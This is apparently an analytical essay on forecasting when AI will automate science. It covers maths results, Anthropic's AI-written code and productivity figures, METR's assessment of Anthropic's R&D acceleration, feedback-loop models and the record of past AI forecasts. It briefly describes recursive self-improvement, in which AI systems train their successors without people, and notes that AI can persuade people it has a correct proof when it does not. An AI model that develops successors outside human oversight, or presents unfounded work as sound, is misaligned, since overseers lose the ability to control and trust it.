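The evidence that AI performs at human level is strongest for proving stated theorems. In October 2025, a claim that AI had solved ten Erdős problems proved false, because it had only found existing solutions in the literature. A year later, AI was solving some of the hardest problems on Bloom's list of these problems. Researchers have tested AI on whole studies, laboratory work and the choice of questions only once or twice each, so there is no comparable trend for these. Forecasting automated science from capability trends therefore assumes that progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to stages of research where success is harder to check.

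Automating research also requires progress at every stage. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six stages an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the stages are independent, the chance that all six do is 26%. If they depend on the same underlying ability, it could be as high as 80%. Progress at different stages is probably related, since the same models improve at all of them, but the shadow evaluations show that engineering can be far ahead of judgement.

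Those evaluations are also the most direct test of whether AI agents can combine separate research skills to do science. The agents could review literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and obtain useful criticism, but they failed to combine these skills into a good study. They did not spend enough time on promising ideas or notice which criticisms mattered most. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that AI could learn project management like any other task, but the difficulty then lies with the second premise, because project management is open-ended work and AI has done poorly on tests of it. Even if agents did combine these skills successfully, science would not necessarily become much faster, because any remaining slow step limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

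Critics say that AI recombines known ideas and has not introduced a new concept. The unit-distance proof and the August results support this, because most of the ideas behind them were already in the literature. Wiblin says a sudden insight from AI that changed how people saw a problem would be stronger evidence that it was close to doing research in other fields, but he knows of no example so far.

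But scientists spend most of their time applying known methods to new problems, so human-level science does not require frequent conceptual breakthroughs. Arul Shankar, who also checked the unit-distance proof, thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Gowers notes that proofs needing a long series of hints are also very hard for people to find. His distinction between proofs and counterexamples explains less than it did in May, because counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Mathematicians will need time to work out how many of the remaining results contain new ideas. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon match the best scientists, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will match typical ones.

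Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely report the failures. Wood makes this point about the unit-distance result, and adds that AI can convince people it has a proof more easily than it can find a correct one. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should be considered unverified until others can use the model.

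Selective reporting was a strong objection before August 2026. Since then, Epoch's test has given a known success rate, and OpenAI has said how many problems it tried. The success rates are low, but still remarkable for problems that defeated experts for decades. Selective reporting cannot make a correct proof wrong, but it can make AI look more reliable than it is. It remains a serious problem in fields other than mathematics, which have few tests with a fixed set of problems.

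Reports disagree on the cost of the ten August results. Scientific American gives a total of $2,000, while Willison (2026) gives up to $2,000 for each and notes that OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. Epoch's figures include failures. Its main test cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. All its attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, or over $44,000 each. The average was higher partly because 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

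For the October release, Leech and colleagues estimate the average computing cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem that OpenAI says it fully solved. These are modest sums for solving an important open problem, so cost is not a strong objection in mathematics. Cost matters more in fields where each failed attempt uses up materials and months of laboratory time, and where no program can identify the successes.

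**Physical experiments.** AI systems cannot do most laboratory work, and the trial with novices found no sign that AI instructions make up for a lack of experience. AI could still reach human-level science by directing technicians, but it would need to plan experiments that work in a real laboratory, notice when something goes wrong, and decide what to try next. Neither the mathematics results nor the shadow evaluations tested these abilities. A laboratory version of the shadow evaluation could test them by having an AI direct trained technicians on an unpublished question in biology or chemistry and having the original scientists grade the result.

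## AI that speeds up AI research

AI has produced its best research results in mathematics, but forecasters give more weight to its work on AI itself. A system that finds a better way to train models helps produce a stronger successor, which can then help build the next one. Forecasters call this a feedback loop. In its extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors without people.

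AI research is also the science where AI can already do the most. Its experiments are computer programs, many of which produce results quickly, and an AI system can run them without technicians or a wet laboratory.

Forecasts that extrapolate past trends may give dates that are too late. Most of the benchmark scores and time horizons they use come from years in which people did nearly all the research, and progress should speed up if AI now does a growing part of it. Forecasters need to know how much AI already speeds up research and whether that speedup is growing.

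### Code, productivity and research speed-up

The research speed-up is how many times faster research goes with AI help than it would without. With a speed-up of 2, a company does in six months what would otherwise have taken it a year. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI. Companies instead publish figures that are easier to collect but measure other things.

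How much a given share of AI-written code speeds up research depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to programming. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week programming, and AI does 80% of that work without taking any of her time. Her work then takes 32% less time, so by Amdahl's law she works about 1.5 times as fast. The same 80% would make someone who programs all day five times as fast.

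Output per person is a closer measure, but it depends on what counts as output. Lines of code are easy to count but also easy to inflate. People can estimate their own productivity, but they may be judging how quickly they finish tasks rather than how much the finished work is worth. In a METR (2026) survey that asked about both, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

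Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition, which it calls serial labour acceleration. At 4 times, a company would be indifferent between its present AI tools and a world without AI in which its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. This measures only labour, but research also needs computers, and staff who work four times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

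### What the companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most figures on AI-assisted AI research. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its main programs in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The share was a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that the company's leaders estimate the share at more than 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. Engineers still direct and review the work.

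Anthropic also found that each person merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before coding agents. The company warns in *When AI builds itself* that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple version, researchers spend a third of their time on code both before and after adopting agents, and code and other work can partly replace each other in the usual way economists assume. Eight times the code then multiplies their total output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. The result depends on the assumption about quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with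 him.

The staff's own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about its Mythos Preview model, and the median respondent said it multiplied their output by 4. Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower, and Redwood Research considered a fourfold serial labour acceleration very unlikely. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the effect of the best internal model at 12 times on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Employees answering such polls have little reason to consider carefully how much they would have done without AI.

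A controlled experiment would be more reliable but has become difficult to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools help developers by having them do some of their tasks without AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. The study therefore missed the developers who benefit most from AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI tools currently help developers.

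In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to sort the work into levels of automation, so the figure depends partly on how generously those models rate work done by AI.

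The 26% share does not translate directly into a speed-up. If that work would have filled 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times faster. Staff also use AI as an assistant in the other 74%, and they would have to do that work only about 1.26 times faster to reach a total speed-up of 1.7. The published share is therefore compatible with quite a large speed-up, although supervision takes time and experiments still have to run.

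Scores on tests of particular skills have also risen steeply. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Because this test has one clear score, it measures engineering skill but gives little evidence of whether a model can choose a good experiment. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described its most concrete task tests as beginning to saturate.

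OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself, and its internal data on real tasks look less impressive than the name. In October, its agents still could not complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

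Companies chose to publish all these figures about themselves, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, and METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, spending on AI agents and records of how efficiently the company trains its models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

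The part of the estimate that METR could publish works as follows:

1. Take the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released.
2. Date each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it fits on the same timeline as the public ones.
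3. Estimate how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025, and divide the later rate by the earlier one.

Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that the public could not yet use. Anyone who follows only product launches sees the trend some months late.

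The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is spread. That assumption determines how far apart the strongest models are on the scale. With other choices, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so nobody can settle the matter by checking whether a point at the top is as large as one at the bottom.

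The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. If Anthropic was improving unusually slowly before October 2025, and its normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast. METR gives this as a reason its estimate could be too high. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

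Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence that readers cannot see, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

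Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

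### Whether the companies and METR disagree

Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, likewise found no sustained doubling of the company's research pace due to AI.

Part of the difference is that METR's "about twice" refers to the whole change in pace, whatever caused it, whereas Anthropic was talking about the share that comes from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure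 from METR's report.

There is also disagreement over how Anthropic presented its own evidence. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

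The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration of research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line.

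### Whether AI is the cause

The 80% matters more than the 1.9 for forecasting, because if AI causes most of the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it. If something else causes most of it, the pace may settle at a new level.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That weakens the suspicion Todd raised in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in compute. The other possible causes are harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR thinks other causes played a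 large part when it began in late 2025.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index may have sped up because the company got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, rather than because of AI agents. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credits AI agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores sped up by roughly the same factor about a year later, and have since risen in what looks like a straight line. The leading score across the industry has not sped up twice.

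Nostalgebraist's objection fits an earlier result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. The objection also explains why the ratio falls when METR includes all developers. It does not explain why Anthropic's researchers report trying so many more ideas, and METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. But the objection shows that the pace can double without AI doing the research, and METR's published evidence cannot rule out that this happened.

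If better training methods caused a single change in the trend, the scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new rate. If AI is the cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. A third possibility, which dprkay found matches the points well, is a one-time jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. With only three unreleased models at the end of the graph, it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

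The AI Futures Project's forecasters had not expected a speed-up this large. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They concluded that their model was wrong. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When a noisy measurement contradicts several informed forecasts, measurement error usually explains part of the gap, so a forecaster who trusted those forecasts should move towards METR's number but not all the way.

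### A constant speed-up and a growing one

Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI speeds up progress by a constant factor of 1.7, the wait falls to 24 / 1.7, or about 14 months. That brings the date forward by about ten months, which is less than the gap between most forecasters' dates.

A growing speed-up changes the forecast much more. One of the cases that Lifland and colleagues ran assumes an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which is growth of 42% in six months. If it keeps growing at that rate, the 24 months of work take about 10. A true feedback loop is stronger still, because the speed-up then grows with the progress made and not with the calendar. From May to November, on these figures, AI research covered about 8.6 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the speed-up rises by 42% with every further 8.6 months' worth, the wait in months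 is

(1 − e^(−0.0404 × W)) / (1.7 × 0.0404)

where W is the work remaining, in months at the old pace.

| Work remaining, at the old pace | Constant speed-up of 1.7 | Speed-up grows 42% every six months | Speed-up grows with progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 14 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 60 months | 35 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| 120 months | 71 months | 28 months | 14 months |

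The three assumptions differ by five months for a near milestone and by almost five years for a distant one. In the last column, no amount of work takes longer than about 14 and a half months. But to finish the 120 months of work that quickly, AI would have to speed up research more than 200 times by the end, which it could hardly do on a fixed supply of computers. The growth rate is also calculated from two uncertain numbers. If the speed-up in May was actually 1.5, the rate is 13% in six months instead of 42%.

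Forecasters also have to avoid counting AI's contribution to research twice. Recent trends, such as the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, already include whatever AI contributed in those years, so multiplying them by 1.7 would count that contribution again. Forecasters should apply the full speed-up only to trends from before AI was much use to researchers, and adjust recent trends only for further growth in the speed-up.

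### What could hold the loop back

Experiments need computers, and AI researchers can't program their way around a shortage of them entirely. Economists often represent this by treating research output as a product of labour and computing:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If the supply of computers for experiments stays fixed, only the first factor grows.

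| Productivity of staff with AI | Pace of progress if a = 0.5 | Pace of progress if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much bigger than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. With a = 0.5, progress speeds up 1.7-fold only if staff become 2.9 times as productive. Anthropic's employees could also be right about their 12-fold gain even if progress only doubled, provided computing matters much more than labour. Nobody has a good estimate of a, and the formula doesn't account for any experiments that AI makes cheaper to run.

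Progress is also limited because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes AI 2.5 times as productive at research, the next doubling takes 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it makes AI only 1.5 times as productive, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. A shortage of computers can turn acceleration into a slowdown. With a = 0.5, a 2.5-fold gain in productivity becomes a 1.6-fold gain in research, and each doubling takes about a quarter longer than the last.

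METR initially expected much the same. It thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs. After seeing Anthropic's data, it found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". As long as people have to make those contributions, their time also limits the loop.

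Naam's objection to the benchmarks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also counts against a strong feedback loop. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks. On real research tasks at OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is typical, AI's contribution to research will grow more slowly than its test scores, and the loop will be weaker than the AECI trend implies. Naam acknowledges that his evidence on Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, is thin because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic's models were getting better at benchmarks twice as fast while the messy part of research sped up much less.

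## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and their record helps show which kinds of evidence to trust. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many forecasters also predicted when AI would master a particular task or reach a particular test score, and enough of those dates have passed to compare forecasting methods.

### Predictions by judgement alone

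The founders of AI research expected fast progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over science in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

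Muehlhauser (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy, found that popular accounts make some of these predictions sound wilder than they were. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article has several obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

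The founders were also more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The majority who said 50 years or less were too early, but the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon.

Many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of thinking, and that a program that mastered it would therefore reveal principles that worked everywhere. They also took success on small problems as a sign that the same methods would work on large ones. Those methods searched through possible plans, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10^20 possible twenty-step plans.

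A few people saw the difficulty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day in a 1965 report that Muehlhauser thinks was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job. That describes today's neural networks fairly well. Muehlhauser says he cannot know whether these arguments would have persuaded him at the time.

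Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give a more general reason to expect poor predictions. Experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. They also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from "insight", progress that comes from new ideas. People forecast grind fairly well, but insight is hard to forecast, and mathematicians rarely even try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecast based on growing computer power assumes that human-level AI requires no new ideas, and many of the forecasters never defended that assumption.

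Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan, so the data did not support the popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

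Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrongly concluded that experts' AI predictions did not differ from those of non-experts. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, they seem to have mistaken a spreadsheet column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority for one recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54% of AGI researchers had named a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

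The collection is also a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

If every generation predicts AI in about twenty years, one of them will eventually be right. A 2011 forecast of 16 to 25 years gives a date between 2027 and 2036, which may turn out to be correct. If it does, that would be weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything I. J. Good did not.

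### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

The surveys of AI researchers are easier to score because they also asked about narrow tasks. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median dates from that survey and the 2022 survey with what had happened by 2023.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Median date in 2022 survey | Achieved by 2023? |
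|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Yes, 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, 2021 |
| Transcribe varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | Yes, 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
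| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | No |

The 2016 survey respondents' forecasts look good. Alexander counted six milestones that they placed too early and six that they placed too late. The 2022 respondents' forecasts look much worse. They predicted 2027 for the poker milestone, which a program had already reached three years before the survey, and four to ten years for five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey ended.

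Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Researchers may give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a moderately hard task, whatever year they are asked. They would then say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event happened in 2023, the first forecast would look much better than the second, although both came from the same habit. The surveys partly support this idea. Over the six years between them, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers always gave the same number of years, and not at all if their beliefs were stable.

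His scoring exaggerates the errors in the 2022 survey in one respect. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so when he made the comparison in 2023, milestones could have come early but not late. A better check uses the dates by which researchers gave each milestone only a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived before those dates, but eight did. Some of the eight had already happened when the researchers answered, which suggests that the researchers were not following the field closely outside their own specialities.

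A 2019 survey shows that forecasts of distant dates change little with events or with the wording of the question. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 296 researchers about a weaker kind of human-level AI than the 2016 survey had used. Machines had to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, instead of every task better and more cheaply. Machines should meet the weaker standard sooner, but the median date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers when analysed in the same way.

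Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier replies. This group received the original definition, and its median moved from 2062 to 2076, a wait of 57 years instead of 46. The change is not statistically significant in such a small group, so it is weak evidence that they had become more pessimistic, but it gives no sign that three years of news had shortened their forecasts. Over the same period, researchers moved several narrower milestones earlier. For example, the date by which they gave even odds of an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, which makes some comparisons unreliable.

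The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which Gowers thought worthy of a top journal, came 40 years before the date the 2016 survey group had forecast for AI proving theorems of that standard, and 11 years before the 2022 group's date. The survey also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, which the model did not do, so on a strict reading the milestone has not been met.

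Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem by around 2050. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers put the date at about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Experts may take several years to confirm the proof. If it is correct, AI solved a famous open problem about 28 years earlier than the 2024 survey forecast.

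### Contests on test scores

Forecasters who compete to predict benchmark scores have better data than survey respondents, because they can use a test's past trend, but they still did badly at first. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest that included MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school pupils. The best system then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, but slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

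The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions since settled and finds that language models scored much higher than expected on mathematics, general knowledge and reading tests. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions about world events, underestimated progress more than the specialists did.

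Shannon had described a likely cause in 1963, writing that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Todd admits to making this mistake. Near the bottom of a test's scale, steady progress multiplies the score instead of adding to it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as "two points a year" will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% the next year instead of 20%.

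The forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly junior and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
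| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

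Two of the starting scores rose during the survey, when OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. The least accurate forecast was for Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others had expected companies to hide high scores. The good results came from people who already believed in rapid progress, so these results may not be typical.

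The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the survey for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. Compared with that figure, the forecast implied only about an eighth of a doubling in the remaining eight months, which takes two weeks if horizons double every four months. Some experts had presumably answered before they saw the new figure, and any single measurement is uncertain, but even a much slower trend would have passed 3.4 hours well before December.

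### Todd's scoring and *AI 2027*

Todd compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast faster progress than most. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best system scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In October he thought his forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was on track.

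In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. It did, and he thinks his early forecasts failed mainly because he had often chosen a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. After he corrected this at the end of 2025, his forecasts became more accurate.

According to Todd, company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The best-documented example roughly fits. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, though other companies were probably further behind. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts Amodei's forecast as a miss, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025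 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how often company leaders are right.

Todd's comparison has its own weakness. He chose the questions, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress supports his own view. But the test scores are public, and superforecasters also did worse than the specialists in the institute's earlier tournament.

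*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent forecast. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that to 75%. Todd, citing one of the project's 2026 updates, gives 70 to 90%. At 65%, a milestone that the scenario places 24 months ahead would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. This conversion is less reliable for later milestones, because the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, and progress in 2025 can't show whether that will happen.

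The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected reality to fall somewhat behind it. Observer judged that the scenario had been right about the rise of agents in programming and research, while agents for shoppers had disappointed. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

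### Abilities and their effects

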